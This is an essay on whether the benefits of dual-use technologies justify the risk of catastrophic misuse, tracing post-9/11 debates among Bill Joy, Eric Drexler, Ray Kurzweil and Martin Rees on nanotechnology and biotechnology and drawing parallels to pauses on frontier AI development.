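# Dual-use technology after September 2001: can great benefits justify the risk of catastrophic misuse?

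## How September 2001 sharpened an old question

A dual-use technology can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. People were arguing about such technologies long before 2001. The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, also led to nuclear power. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) note that the work's potential for both good and harm already troubled the project's scientists.

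Officials who license exports use the term "dual-use" more narrowly. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, a dual-use item has both civil applications and applications in terrorism, armed forces or weapons of mass destruction. The broad sense is too inclusive, since it covers almost everything. Grinbaum and Adomaitis give the example of kitchen knives, which are used in at least half of knife crimes but which nobody regulates as a dangerous technology. They suggest reserving the term for technologies with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. The extreme case is catastrophic misuse, the deliberate use of a technology to cause mass death or comparable damage.

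Deliberate misuse is a different problem from accident, because a person who means harm looks for whatever the defenders failed to plan for. Bruce Schneier, a computer security specialist, gave an example in the issue of his newsletter that followed the September attacks (Schneier (2001), in *Crypto-Gram*). Airlines' refusal to carry a bag unless its owner boards the plane works well against bombers who want to live but doesn't stop suicide bombers. AI systems that escape human control are a further problem, because they can cause harm that nobody intended, but this problem bears on the argument about misuse only occasionally.

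### The technologies in dispute

In 2001 the argument was mostly about molecular nanotechnology, or molecular manufacturing, the proposed building of products atom by atom with programmable molecular machines. Nobody had built such machines. Companies were starting to manufacture nanoscale materials, such as carbon nanotubes, but those are a different technology. In a letter on the website Edge, K. Eric Drexler, who by his own account introduced the word "nanotechnology" in the mid-1980s, predicted that molecular manufacturing would bring computers a billion times more powerful, aerospace vehicles with 98% less structural mass, and medical tools that repair cells at the molecular level.

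Much of the fear about molecular nanotechnology came from self-replication, the ability of an organism, machine or program to copy itself, as bacteria and computer viruses do. Self-replication matters because the eventual harm does not depend on how much an attacker starts with. If something doubles every hour, one copy becomes almost 17 million in a day, provided it finds enough material and nobody stops it.

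People now have the same argument about AI. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, has so many uses that nobody can list all its possible misuses in advance. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download, alter and run its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. Its developer cannot recall it, even from a user who turns out to be dangerous.

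The precautionary principle, a term from regulation, is the view that a serious possible harm justifies restraint before anyone has proved the harm. In practice, it shifts the burden of proof, so that the people who want to proceed have to show that the work is safe enough, rather than their opponents having to show that it is dangerous.

### Autumn 2001

On September 11, 2001, nineteen men hijacked four airliners. According to the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry, they carried only small knives, box cutters and cans of Mace or pepper spray. They flew two planes into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in a field in Pennsylvania after its passengers fought back. More than 2,600 people died at the World Trade Center, 125 at the Pentagon and 256 on the planes.

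A week later, letters containing anthrax spores entered the mail. Those to the news anchor Tom Brokaw and the editor of the *New York Post* were postmarked September 18, and those to the senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy were postmarked October 9. *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* (2002), by federal and state health investigators, reports 22 cases by November 20, five of them fatal. Spores had leaked along the letters' whole path, and 12 of the 22 patients were mail handlers.

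Between the two mailings, on September 25, the *New York Times* published Gina Kolata's *When Science Inadvertently Aids an Enemy* (2001). Kolata began with cryptography. In the 1970s Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, and his colleagues devised codes they believed were unbreakable, and they wanted the public to have them. The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, tried to restrict the work. The academics published anyway, and companies soon sold the results. After the attacks Hellman was no longer sure about the decision. He told Kolata that he could defend it as exactly right, or could say that with enough foresight he "would never have published those papers."

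This regret had little factual basis. Kolata acknowledged that the hijackers might have relied on hand-delivered notes, and five days later Schneier pointed readers to a news report that al-Qaeda had not used encryption to plan the attacks. Still, Senator Judd Gregg and other officials were calling for limits on strong encryption, and 72 percent of Americans in a poll Schneier cited thought anti-encryption laws would be at least somewhat helpful in preventing similar attacks. Schneier objected that such laws would take encryption away from bankers, hospitals and air-traffic controllers without stopping terrorists from getting it elsewhere.

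Kolata then turned to nanotechnology. Ralph Merkle, a former collaborator of Hellman's, now worked in the field and felt he was living through the same dispute twice. Drexler had at first considered telling nobody how the technology could be abused, for fear of giving terrorists ideas, but he changed his mind when he saw that other people would think of the abuses too. He became chairman of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that aims to prepare society for nanotechnology, and its members told Kolata that openness was safer. Merkle reasoned that a society that refuses to develop a technology also fails to understand it, and so cannot defend itself when someone else develops it.

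The trade publication *Small Times* took up the subject on November 2, with the anthrax cases still in the news. In Carroll (2001), *Nanotech's Dark Side Debated in the Aftershock of Sept. 11*, people in the field took the danger seriously. Glenn Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee, had no doubt that Osama bin Laden would use nanoweapons if he had them. Christine Peterson, Foresight's president, said nanotechnology experts could create a threat tougher than anthrax spores. She added that most researchers had until then thought about safeguards against accidents and were only starting to think about deliberate abuse.

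None of them wanted to stop. Peterson expected government regulation in the end, but thought that the field was too primitive for anyone to know what the rules should be. Merkle called it premature to debate what to classify, since scientists did not even agree that nanotechnology would lead to self-replicating molecular manufacturing. Reynolds held that "the best defense against nanotech misuse is good nanotechnology." As a debate this was rather lopsided, because Reynolds, Peterson and Merkle all had positions at Foresight. The missing opponent was Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems, a computer company, who had argued for giving up the most dangerous technologies in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Joy did get a hearing on November 19, on a panel at Washington National Cathedral with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose replies appear in Kurzweil (2001), *Are We Becoming an Endangered Species?*

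The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) brought the question to scientists in general with a public forum in Washington on December 18. One of its committees had asked for the forum two weeks after the attacks, and four hundred people registered. In an address included in AAAS's *The War on Terrorism* (2001), John Marburger, the White House science adviser, said that it would be "foolish to turn aside now from the course of discovery." He treated science chiefly as a source of defenses, most of which needed only engineering and deployment. The main exception was bioterrorism, where he thought more research was necessary.

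Drexler spoke in the afternoon session, on the responsibilities of scientists. He described nanotechnology as having "extreme upsides, extreme downsides," according to Small Times' *Drexler Warns Terror Symposium* (2001), and said that people trying to picture the transition were still very uncomfortable with it. He also complained that many researchers had welcomed the word "nanotechnology" while it was fashionable and now wanted to distance themselves from the consequences of their work. Gerold Yonas of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons and research laboratory, told the same audience that nobody could stop any advance. He concluded that people should work out the rules long before the technology arrives, according to quotations reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler warns symposium about NT dangers* (2001).

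### What the attacks were evidence for

Catastrophic misuse requires someone who is both willing and able. The events of autumn 2001 proved that some people are willing to use civilian technology for mass killing and die doing it, but they are much weaker evidence about ability. Drexler made the point about willingness at once, in a letter to Foresight Institute members about those who abuse technology "from airliners to anthrax."

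The evidence of ability is much weaker. The 9/11 Commission found that most of the hijackers were not well educated, though four had trained as pilots. Al-Qaeda was competent as an organization. It could recruit, vet and train people, move them and their money across the world, and keep a plot going for years. But it invented and built nothing. Schneier wrote, "Nothing they did was novel, yet the attack was completely new." Reynolds told Kolata that people who spend their time on very sophisticated threats can miss the simple ones. One could also argue that a group that can kill thousands with box cutters has little reason to take on a difficult research program. The anthrax letters are better evidence of scientific skill, but nobody in 2001 knew who had sent them, and the Justice Department concluded in 2010 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a US biodefense scientist who had acted alone.

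### Why nobody gave up aviation

The airliner is a good first example of a dual-use technology because the harm was enormous, yet no one took it as a reason to give up air travel. Governments and airlines restricted access to aircraft and made them easier for crews to defend. On November 19 President Bush signed the Aviation and Transportation Security Act. CHDS's *Aviation and Transportation Security Act* lists its main provisions as screening by federal officials, inspection of all checked baggage, more air marshals and reinforced cockpit doors. According to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which the act created, private contractors ran the checkpoints before the attacks, and passengers could bring blades of up to four inches on board.

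Not all of the new rules were sensible. Schneier thought that the ban on nail clippers and small scissors, which came in before the act, gave little more than the appearance of security. He thought more highly of the locked, reinforced cockpit doors that the Israeli airline El Al already used, and the 9/11 Commission later listed the failure to harden American cockpit doors as a missed opportunity. The other large change was in how people responded to hijackings, and it cost nothing. Crews had assumed that they should land and negotiate. The passengers on the fourth plane knew that America was under attack and abandoned that assumption. Their plane crashed 77 minutes after the first one hit.

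This answer was good enough because of particular facts about aircraft. Airliners are large and few, and a hijacker has to pass through an airport to reach one, where he can be stopped. A hijacked plane does not produce more hijacked planes. Though the damage was terrible, the country was still able to study what had happened and fit better cockpit doors. The defenses also cost little compared with the value of flying.

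The answer gets worse without those facts. With a self-replicating weapon, a single failure to control access could be enough. With a published design or an open-weight model, there may be no way to control access, because anyone can copy it and pass it on. If the first attack were large enough, there might be no chance to learn from it, and if defending cost far more than attacking, learning would not help much. These conditions don't always occur together. Access to encryption can't be controlled either, because it is mathematics, which Schneier said nobody can ban, but a secret message does not kill anyone by itself. Much of the later disagreement is about the factual question of whether any technology is both easy to copy and capable of catastrophic harm.

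### Four points of restraint

There are four points at which people can hold a technology back.

- Research. Scientists can decline to investigate, or governments can decline to pay. In 1975, as Kolata recounts, molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed to hold off on gene-transfer experiments until they could show that the work was safe. They resumed within a few years. After researchers altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between mammals, Grinbaum and Adomaitis report, a freeze on US federal funding for such work lasted until 2017.
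- Construction. People can study the principles and still not build the dangerous thing. The international convention on biological weapons works this way: it leaves biology alone and forbids the weapons. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organization, called for a temporary halt to developing language models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest.
- Publication. Researchers can do the work and keep the results to themselves, as the National Security Agency wanted with Hellman's codes and as Drexler once considered doing. Journals restricted the H5N1 papers for only a few months.
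- Access. The technology exists and people know how it works, but not everyone may use it. Airport screening and cockpit doors are restraints of this kind. So are the safeguards on AI models, meaning measures such as refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on who may use a model at all.

Holding back research gives up the most, because it prevents the benefits as well as the danger, along with any knowledge that defenders might need. Restricting access keeps most of the benefits, but someone has to maintain the restrictions for as long as the technology is dangerous. The choice is also partly irreversible, because a country achieves little by refusing to do research whose results are already public, and a developer can no longer decide who uses a model after its weights are released.

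When a technology promises large benefits but could also let a few people deliberately cause mass death, at which of these points, if any, should people hold it back, how firmly, and on what evidence? Joy proposes relinquishment, giving up both the development of the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of the knowledge behind them. Drexler and Kurzweil would have responsible developers press ahead. Drexler stresses speed and openness, while Kurzweil proposes "fine-grained relinquishment," a ban on specific dangerous designs or uses but not on whole fields. Defenders of free innovation put the burden of proof on those who want restraint and would leave inventors alone until someone has shown actual harm. Advocates of differential technological development would speed up protective technologies and slow dangerous ones, limiting access to the latter until the defenses are ready.

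## The case for giving up the most dangerous technologies

Bill Joy was an unlikely person to call for relinquishment. He had co-founded Sun Microsystems, developed the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and worked on the programming language Java. Joy dates his unease to a conversation in a hotel bar in autumn 1998, when Kurzweil told him that people would become robots or fuse with them. Joy had always considered such talk science fiction. The next summer a physicist friend told him that circuits built from individual molecules were now practical. He concluded that by 2030 computers could be a million times as powerful as those of 2000, which seemed to him enough to make Kurzweil's predictions possible. His essay appeared in *Wired* in April 2000.

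### From rare materials to knowledge

Joy first explains why twentieth-century weapons were hard to get. Nuclear weapons required closely guarded information and raw materials that most people could not obtain. Chemical and biological weapons programs tended to need large facilities. Joy thinks that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics remove these obstacles, so that individuals or small groups could cause accidents and abuses on a scale once possible only for states. He calls the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction." The scarce ingredient of such a weapon is know-how, which anyone can copy without having to mine or refine a material like uranium.

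Joy also warns about self-replication. A bomb goes off once, but a single released organism or machine can become many. He had spent 25 years working on computer networks, where runaway copying is a familiar nuisance that at worst takes down a network, whereas in an organism it would do physical damage. In May 2000, the day after the "I Love You" computer virus spread around the world, he told a Harvard audience that someone might soon distribute a "self-propagating bomb" just as easily, The Harvard Crimson reported.

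Joy fears a weapon that many people could make and that would replicate after they released it. His argument needs both properties. If a weapon required only knowledge but could not replicate, many people could use it, though each could do only limited harm. If it could replicate but required a huge laboratory, it would mostly stay with governments.

Commerce makes the new technologies harder to stop. Governments developed the earlier weapons in their own laboratories, but companies are developing these through small advances that each look sensible, and nobody makes money by publicizing the dangers. Joy also doubts that people will stop a project once it has momentum. The Manhattan Project began out of fear that Hitler would get the bomb first, but continued after Germany surrendered. He quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who said the United States dropped the bomb because "nobody had the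 courage or the foresight to say no."

Joy rejects two other ways to avoid the danger. Some people suggested colonizing space with self-copying probes, but most of humanity would stay behind, and the colonists might well take the problem with them. Others proposed defensive shields, which Joy thinks would come too late and be about as dangerous as the weapons. He concludes that relinquishment is "the only realistic alternative."

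Joy's argument by elimination is only as good as its list of options, which is short. He doesn't separately discuss vaccines, disease surveillance or checks on who can buy laboratory supplies. These measures are less ambitious than a shield for the whole biosphere, and it isn't obvious that they share its dangers. He later put money into some of them.

### The odds of extinction

Joy's essay cites two estimates of the chance of human extinction. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk at 30 percent or more. Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through," while acknowledging his reputation for optimism. Joy finds neither estimate encouraging and points out that both leave out disasters short of extinction.

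Leslie's figure comes from *The End of the World* (1996), a survey of many dangers, and covers the next five centuries, a time span Joy does not mention. If the risk were the same in every century, 30 percent over five centuries would be about 7 percent per century. That is still alarming, but a reader of Joy's essay would probably imagine a much more imminent danger. Kurzweil's figure is a remark with no calculation behind it. Neither man was estimating the chance that someone would deliberately misuse one of Joy's three technologies.

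Joy notes that the risk is higher for anyone who accepts the doomsday argument of the physicist Brandon Carter, which Leslie developed. Carter argued that people should be reluctant to believe they are exceptionally early among all the humans who will ever live. Suppose that about 100 billion people have lived so far, and that the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. A randomly chosen human has a 1 in 2 chance of being among the first 100 billion if the total is small, and 1 in 2,000 if it is large. On this reasoning, someone who had given the small total a probability of 1 percent should raise it to about 91 percent.

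In *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*, an October 1999 talk that was the first short version of the essay, Joy called the doomsday argument controversial but took it as support for the suspicion that this is a uniquely dangerous time. It is weak support for his conclusion because, as Leslie himself says, the argument only revises risk estimates people have already made on other grounds. It also contains no information about which technology is dangerous, so it gives no more reason to give up nanotechnology than to give up anything else.

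### What relinquishment would require

Giving up a dangerous technology achieves little if other people keep it, so most of Joy's practical proposals are about checking that everyone has given it up. He wants inspections like those for biological weapons, on an unprecedented scale, covering computer networks as well as physical sites. Companies would have to open their work to scrutiny, and he suggests new protections for intellectual property so that they would not lose their trade secrets. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and would blow the whistle when necessary, "even at high personal cost." Joy expects strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom of action. His model is the American decision to abandon biological weapons.

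Joy himself says that verification gets harder as the forbidden work comes to look more like legitimate work. Nuclear weapons were a fairly easy case because inspectors could measure radioactivity and detect tests, and military uses were reasonably separable from civilian ones. Joy concedes that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics do not divide this way, so by his own rule inspection would work worst on the technologies he wants to inspect. He calls the problem difficult but solvable, without explaining how an inspector would tell a laboratory studying a virus to make a vaccine from one studying it to make a weapon.

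### What Joy said after the attacks

In *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*, a talk at the TED conference in February 2006, Joy recalled being in New York on September 11, 2001. He had a contract to write a book of "more gloomy thoughts" and a hotel room full of books on plague and nuclear explosions. The time and place of the attack surprised him, but not the fact that one had happened. Thousands of people then started writing about the subject, and he eventually abandoned the book. In *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (2003), he had told the journalist Spencer Reiss that he had written two manuscripts. The first was a wake-up call, which nobody needed any more. The second contained remedies, and he was not satisfied with them.

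Joy also told Reiss, "I stand by everything I wrote." That seems true of his diagnosis, though his remedies changed quite a lot. In 2006 he still said that small groups with access to self-replicating technology could cause something like a pandemic, and that attacking is much easier than defending against every possible attack.

Bill Joy moved from proposing limits on research towards proposing limits on publication and access. *Bill Joy in NYT*, Heron's summary of a *New York Times Magazine* profile, reports that by 2004 he wanted guilds of scientists with authority to keep dangerous information from the public. In October 2005 Joy and Kurzweil, supposedly opponents, wrote a joint op-ed against the publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. They asked scientific organizations for international agreements to limit such publications and wanted "a new Manhattan Project" to develop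 defenses against biological threats, as quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil, Joy protest risky natural nanomachine recipe publication*. Joy told Gregory Huang, in *How much do we need to know?* (2006), that restricting some information could greatly reduce the risk "without losing much of our ability to innovate," a smaller sacrifice than he had expected in his 2000 essay.

By then Joy was a partner at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, which had just raised $200 million for biodefense and pandemic preparedness. The firm had also set aside $100 million for environmental technology, and Joy spoke enthusiastically about carbon nanotubes as one material that could help. Danaylov (2010), in *Bill Joy At TED*, interpreted the talk as a move from pessimism to cautious optimism, which is only half right. Joy asked himself whether such investments would solve the larger problem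 he had described in *Wired*, and answered, "I'm afraid the answer is really no." He still thought that access to dangerous information had to be limited.

His other new idea was compulsory insurance. Businesses doing risky research would have to insure against catastrophe, and the most dangerous products would become too expensive to sell. This is attractive for moderate risks, because someone has to estimate the danger and the developer has to pay for it. For the largest risks, it mostly amounts to a ban. If a project had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage, a fair premium would be $1 billion a year, and no insurer could pay the claim. In a footnote to the 2000 essay, Joy had cited a version of this problem, that developers should never develop nanotechnology if they had to bear the full cost of possibly destroying the biosphere. Insurance also does nothing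 directly to stop terrorists, because they won't buy it.

Joy's estimates of the danger are hard to compare because they are about different events. In 2004 he put the chance of a "civilization changing event" at perhaps 50 percent. Two years later he told Huang that he did not expect humanity to go extinct this century, "though we could make a pretty big mess."

### Two other versions from 2003

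Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, reached much the same diagnosis in *Our Final Century*. His title had ended with a question mark, but the British publisher deleted it and the American publisher renamed the book *Our Final Hour*, Rees recalled in the New Statesman (2014). He gave present civilization odds "no better than fifty-fifty" of surviving the century (quoted in *End of the world?*, Issues in Science and Technology). In Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, Rees explained that he meant a 50 percent chance of a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war. He thought it unlikely that everyone would die.

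Rees (2003), in *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, also describes a slightly different mechanism from Joy's. He imagines millions of people able to cause events on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks of the time. One person with the mindset of those who design computer viruses would be enough, without an organized network. If a million people had the ability, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year, there would be one attack a year on average. Rees suspects that repeated attacks would corrode society long before anyone had a weapon that could kill everybody. His version therefore does not depend on a single irreversible disaster, but it does require attacks to be frequent and hard to prevent.

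The anthrax letters are a better example of this danger than the hijackings. More biodefense research can increase the number of people able to carry out an attack. About three years after the letters, Rees told the journalist Stefania Maurizi that it was "a very bad trend" for more and more scientists to have the expertise to create new viruses, and he noted the suspicion that the sender had worked in a US government laboratory.

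Yet Rees does not call for relinquishment. Scientists cannot predict how others will apply their discoveries, he told Vision, so avoiding the risks would mean giving up the benefits, "which we don't want to do." He also expected worldwide regulations to be very hard to enforce. He hoped instead for public discussion, fewer disaffected people and less emphasis on the most threatening technologies. In 2006 he cited the Asilomar moratorium as an example of scientists restraining themselves, but thought a voluntary moratorium would now be harder to achieve, according to Physics Today's *Martin Rees* (2006). Someone can therefore accept nearly all of Joy's premises and still reject relinquishment because it would sacrifice too many benefits and be too hard to enforce.

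In *Enough* (2003), the environmental writer Bill McKibben argues for giving up some technologies. His main target is genetic engineering of embryos, which would also change the children's descendants. He accepts gene therapy that treats an existing patient. His argument is about what would happen if embryo engineering worked, and has little to do with terrorism. He fears that children whose parents had bought their talents could not be sure their achievements were their own, and that people in general would lose much of what gives their lives meaning. Better safeguards against misuse would not answer this objection, because the harm he fears would come from the technology working as parents intended. The book therefore adds little to the case that misuse alone justifies giving up a technology.

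### Calls to halt AI

Joy's essay already combined several kinds of danger. With genetic engineering, he mainly feared an engineered plague, whether from an army, an accident or a terrorist. With nanotechnology, he feared both terrorists and "gray goo," runaway replicators that could start from a simple laboratory accident. With robotics, he mostly feared that machines would displace humanity without anyone meaning harm. The calls to halt AI come mainly from his fears about robotics.

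In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The signatories worried about machine-made propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and loss of control over civilization. Of these, only propaganda is clearly a form of misuse, and it is far less severe than mass killing. The leading developers did not pause, and today's frontier models are far more capable than GPT-4.

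The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 has a narrower target and no fixed end date. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is strong public support for lifting it and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably. The signatories mention national security risks, which could include misuse, but most of their concerns are about extinction and about people losing control, freedom or their economic role.

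People who want to halt AI development tend to emphasize loss of control because it supports a halt more directly than misuse does. A developer worried that a terrorist will use a model can keep the weights private, refuse dangerous requests and monitor customers, and still preserve much of the benefit. But if the developer can't control the model either, restricting customers does not help much, and not building it is the more natural remedy. The misuse argument supports a halt mainly to the extent that these restrictions fail, for example because somebody steals the weights or other developers publish equally capable ones.

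### What the argument needs

Joy suggests that people should proceed with great caution if extinction is "a likely, or even possible, outcome." The mere possibility of extinction does seem to justify caution, but not relinquishment. Almost any policy could end in catastrophe, including relinquishment, since a society that gave up genetic engineering might lack the vaccine it needed in a natural pandemic. Because catastrophe is possible whether or not people give up a technology, they have to compare how likely it is in each case.

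Even a low probability of catastrophe can be a reason to give up a technology. Joy mentions a calculation before the first atomic test that put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so the expected loss was roughly 7,000 lives, a serious loss for one experiment even without counting future generations. But the physicist Edward Teller, whose calculation had raised the worry, said he was later able to dismiss the possibility entirely, so the estimate reflected the physicists' uncertainty more than a real hazard. Estimates of the chance of misuse are at least as uncertain, and physical calculations cannot resolve that uncertainty.

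If the first disaster could be irreversible, people cannot wait for it and then make rules, as governments did with cockpit doors, so they have to act on incomplete evidence. This is a good reply to anyone who demands proof of harm first, but it doesn't determine how much to give up. It also applies less well to pandemics, the danger that Joy emphasized after 2001. A pandemic could kill a great many people, but society would probably survive and learn from it, so the risk of a pandemic would have to be higher than the risk of extinction to justify relinquishment.

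The argument also does not show that society must give up whole fields. Joy writes of relinquishing "certain" technologies and kinds of knowledge, and he agrees that golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, is probably a good thing if its developers take proper care. His premises apply to things that are easy to copy, can replicate and can cause mass harm, which may include the genome of a deadly virus but not carbon nanotubes. To condemn all of genetics or nanotechnology, Joy would need to add that nobody can separate the dangerous parts from the rest in advance. Rees believes something close to this but draws the opposite conclusion, because if the parts are inseparable, giving up the danger means giving up the cures too. Joy's later view that restricting some information would sacrifice little innovation assumes that people can separate them.

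Frontier AI is difficult to divide by subject, since one model may help with both vaccines and weapons. The 2023 and 2025 appeals therefore divided it by capability and would have left less powerful systems alone. This is still partial relinquishment, but a capability limit is less stable than a ban on one virus or one machine. Developers keep getting more capability from the same computing power, so a regulator would have to keep remeasuring which systems exceed the limit.

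## The case for building quickly, in the open and with narrow bans

Drexler and Kurzweil shared Joy's fear of self-replicating technology but rejected his remedy. Drexler wanted responsible developers to finish molecular nanotechnology before anyone could build it in secret, and Kurzweil wanted much narrower bans.

### Six lessons and an appeal for money

Drexler set out his position three months after the attacks in *Nanotechnology: Six Lessons from Sept. 11* (2001), a letter to members of the Foresight Institute that was also a fundraising appeal. He asked for ideas and contacts, but said the most urgent need was cash or stock, and that a donor would match gifts up to $35,000. According to the institute, a second donor later raised the limit to $50,000, and members gave enough by January 31 to claim all of it.

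The appeal may explain why the attacks seemed to vindicate Foresight so completely. In each of the first three lessons, Drexler wrote that the attacks had confirmed, strengthened or validated something the institute already believed. This is a reason to check whether the attacks support his arguments, though not to dismiss them.

He starts by claiming that some people abuse technology for destructive ends and are unlikely to stop before advanced nanotechnology arrives. Few readers would have disputed this in December 2001. His next two lessons, that nanotechnologists should hurry and that openness is the safest strategy, are much more contentious.

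The fourth lesson is that there are "no good excuses for lack of foresight." Drexler quotes the architect William McDonough, who argued that people with no plan to prevent environmental disasters have in effect planned for them. This is a fair criticism of anyone who knows about a particular danger and does nothing. It is less useful for deciding which of many speculative dangers deserve money, and in 2001 molecular nanotechnology had to compete with anthrax for funding.

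In lesson five, Drexler calls it naive to leave prevention to government or industry. He ridicules the ban on sharp objects in aircraft cabins and the officials who were surprised that spores could leak from sealed envelopes. He argues that, except perhaps in the military, government's incentives are too political and its time horizons too short, so at best officials can carry out policies that other people have worked out in advance. Reinforced cockpit doors are quite a good example, since El Al already had them. But no group of volunteers could have made every American airline install them.

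The work therefore fell to Foresight's members. Drexler acknowledged in his last lesson that the institute's existing guidelines "primarily address accidents" and that blocking deliberate abuse was the harder problem. He expected it to take years, even decades, to develop ways to prevent abuse and turn them into official policy. That timeline is hard to reconcile with his advice to hurry, because the technology could arrive before the protections.

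### The argument for speed

Drexler argued for hurrying because delay makes secret projects easier. "Let's do it fast," he wrote, "while it's more difficult, expensive, and harder to conceal." While responsible developers wait, the world's laboratories, computers and tools keep improving, so a project that now needs a large budget will later need a small one and be easier to hide.

Christine Peterson gave a more careful version of the argument to Congress in April 2003, in testimony printed in the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003). She said a project started then would have to be large, so other countries could see and monitor it. She suggested putting it where all interested parties could watch it closely, and cited estimates that it could succeed in 10 to 15 years. If law-abiding countries delayed, she said, they would give up the lead to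 others. She thought that if the democracies failed to develop the technology, it would amount to unilateral disarmament.

I think the argument is right that a ban becomes harder to enforce as tools improve.

 

People's safety, though, depends on the time between when responsible developers succeed and when a dangerous group could. Suppose a secret project would cost $10 billion today, the cost halves every three years, and the group can raise $10 million. The group could afford the project after about ten halvings, or 30 years. If responsible developers start now and take 12 years, they have 18 years to prepare defenses. If they wait ten years, and better tools then let them finish in six, they have 14. So far, this supports Drexler's case against delay. But suppose that starting immediately also spreads tools and know-how, so that the cost halves every two years. The group could then afford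 the project after 20 years, which leaves the developers eight years to prepare. These numbers are invented, but they show that hurrying can shorten the lead as well as lengthen it.

Drexler does not discuss whether haste spreads the technology, but his letter gives some reason to think it would. He wanted to speed up research through technical education, and to reform intellectual property rules so that private monopolies could not capture publicly funded work. Both policies would make development cheaper for everyone, including people who wanted to work in secret. The first working system would also show every government and well-funded group that molecular manufacturing was possible. Peterson told Congress that doubts about this were blocking a funded project.

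The argument also depends on the first builders being responsible. Peterson hoped they would be democracies but acknowledged that this wasn't guaranteed. A crash program could make it less likely that democracies would be first, by starting a race. In his letter on Edge, Drexler urged the US president to make molecular machine systems a central research priority because the resulting technologies would be "economically and strategically decisive." A rival government that believed him would have the same reason to hurry. A democratic government can also employ someone dangerous, as the Justice Department's conclusion about the anthrax letters suggests.

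Finally, being first has to provide lasting protection. Tools keep improving after the first project succeeds, so the cheap secret project that Drexler feared still becomes possible later. The leaders would have to use their head start to build working defenses or set up lasting inspections. The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union tested one, and in that time it achieved neither a defense against them nor an agreement to control them. Drexler could reply that people can't design defenses against a technology they don't understand, so early development at least lets defenders start learning. That is a good reason to do research early, but a weaker reason to finish early. Peterson's proposal is stronger than Drexler's because its safety comes mostly from letting other countries watch.

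A parallel argument about AI is usually called "compute overhang." If developers stop training larger models while manufacturers keep making better chips, unused computing power builds up. When the pause ends, or someone breaks it, a developer could use all of that power at once. Capabilities would then jump, and society would have less time to adapt than if they had grown gradually. The main reply is that a long halt would also reduce the demand that pays for better chips, because companies buy the most advanced ones largely to train and run AI models. This reply is weaker if the pause covers only training, because companies would still buy chips to run existing models. The overhang argument is therefore a reason to include computing power in any pause, and its force against pausing depends on whether governments could do that.

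### The passengers of the fourth plane

Drexler based his case for openness on the passengers who fought back on September 11. He wrote that in under two hours they had solved the problem of airliners hitting buildings, and had done so "open source style," like volunteers who write free software. They shared information about the need, designed a response together and carried it out without pay. He hoped that a similar "bottom-up" network, working like an immune system, could defend against the abuse of nanotechnology.

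The example does support telling people about threats. Passengers who learned that hijackers were now crashing planes could act without waiting for an authority to change the official advice. Drexler added that they might have saved their own lives too if they had known earlier.

But the passengers on Flight 93 shared a warning, which gave nobody a new ability to hijack planes. Publishing a weapon's design, or the weights of a dangerous AI model, gives it to attackers as well as defenders. The passengers also had advantages that other defenders may lack: they could see the attackers, outnumbered them, and needed no special equipment. People exposed to an engineered virus may not know that anyone has attacked them until it has spread widely, and developing a vaccine takes much longer than the passengers' response, which came within two hours of the first hijacking. The passengers learned what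 to do from the fate of three earlier planes, so this kind of defense works only if society can survive the first attacks.

"Openness" can mean several policies. Peterson asked Congress for an open international program with a parallel project to verify arms control, so she mainly wanted broad participation and inspection. Glenn Reynolds suggested in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003) that open-source designs might be more robust and harder to abuse, but conceded that they could conflict with other controls. Open-source designs certainly conflict with Foresight's own guidelines, which Drexler helped to write. Under these guidelines, only responsible developers should be able to develop molecular manufacturing, and they should take security measures against unplanned distribution of their designs. So Drexler presumably did not want everyone to have the designs.

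### How finely to relinquish

Kurzweil had already replied to Joy in *Promise and Peril* (2000). He accepted that the dangers were real, and said he often defended Joy against critics who thought the technologies Joy feared were impossible. He said they disagreed about "the granularity of relinquishment." Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, wanted to give up all modern technology. Joy, as Kurzweil understood him, wanted to give up broad fields such as nanotechnology, while Kurzweil favored a much narrower, fine-grained relinquishment.

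Kurzweil thought it impossible to give up nanotechnology as a field because it isn't a single project. Engineers in many industries are making things smaller for different reasons, and this trend leads to nanotechnology. He also thought a broad ban would drive the work underground. His main objection was that such a ban would deprive people of the technology's benefits. Biotechnology had already produced human insulin and better AIDS treatments, and he asked whether society should tell millions of cancer patients that it was canceling new treatments because someone might one day misuse the same techniques.

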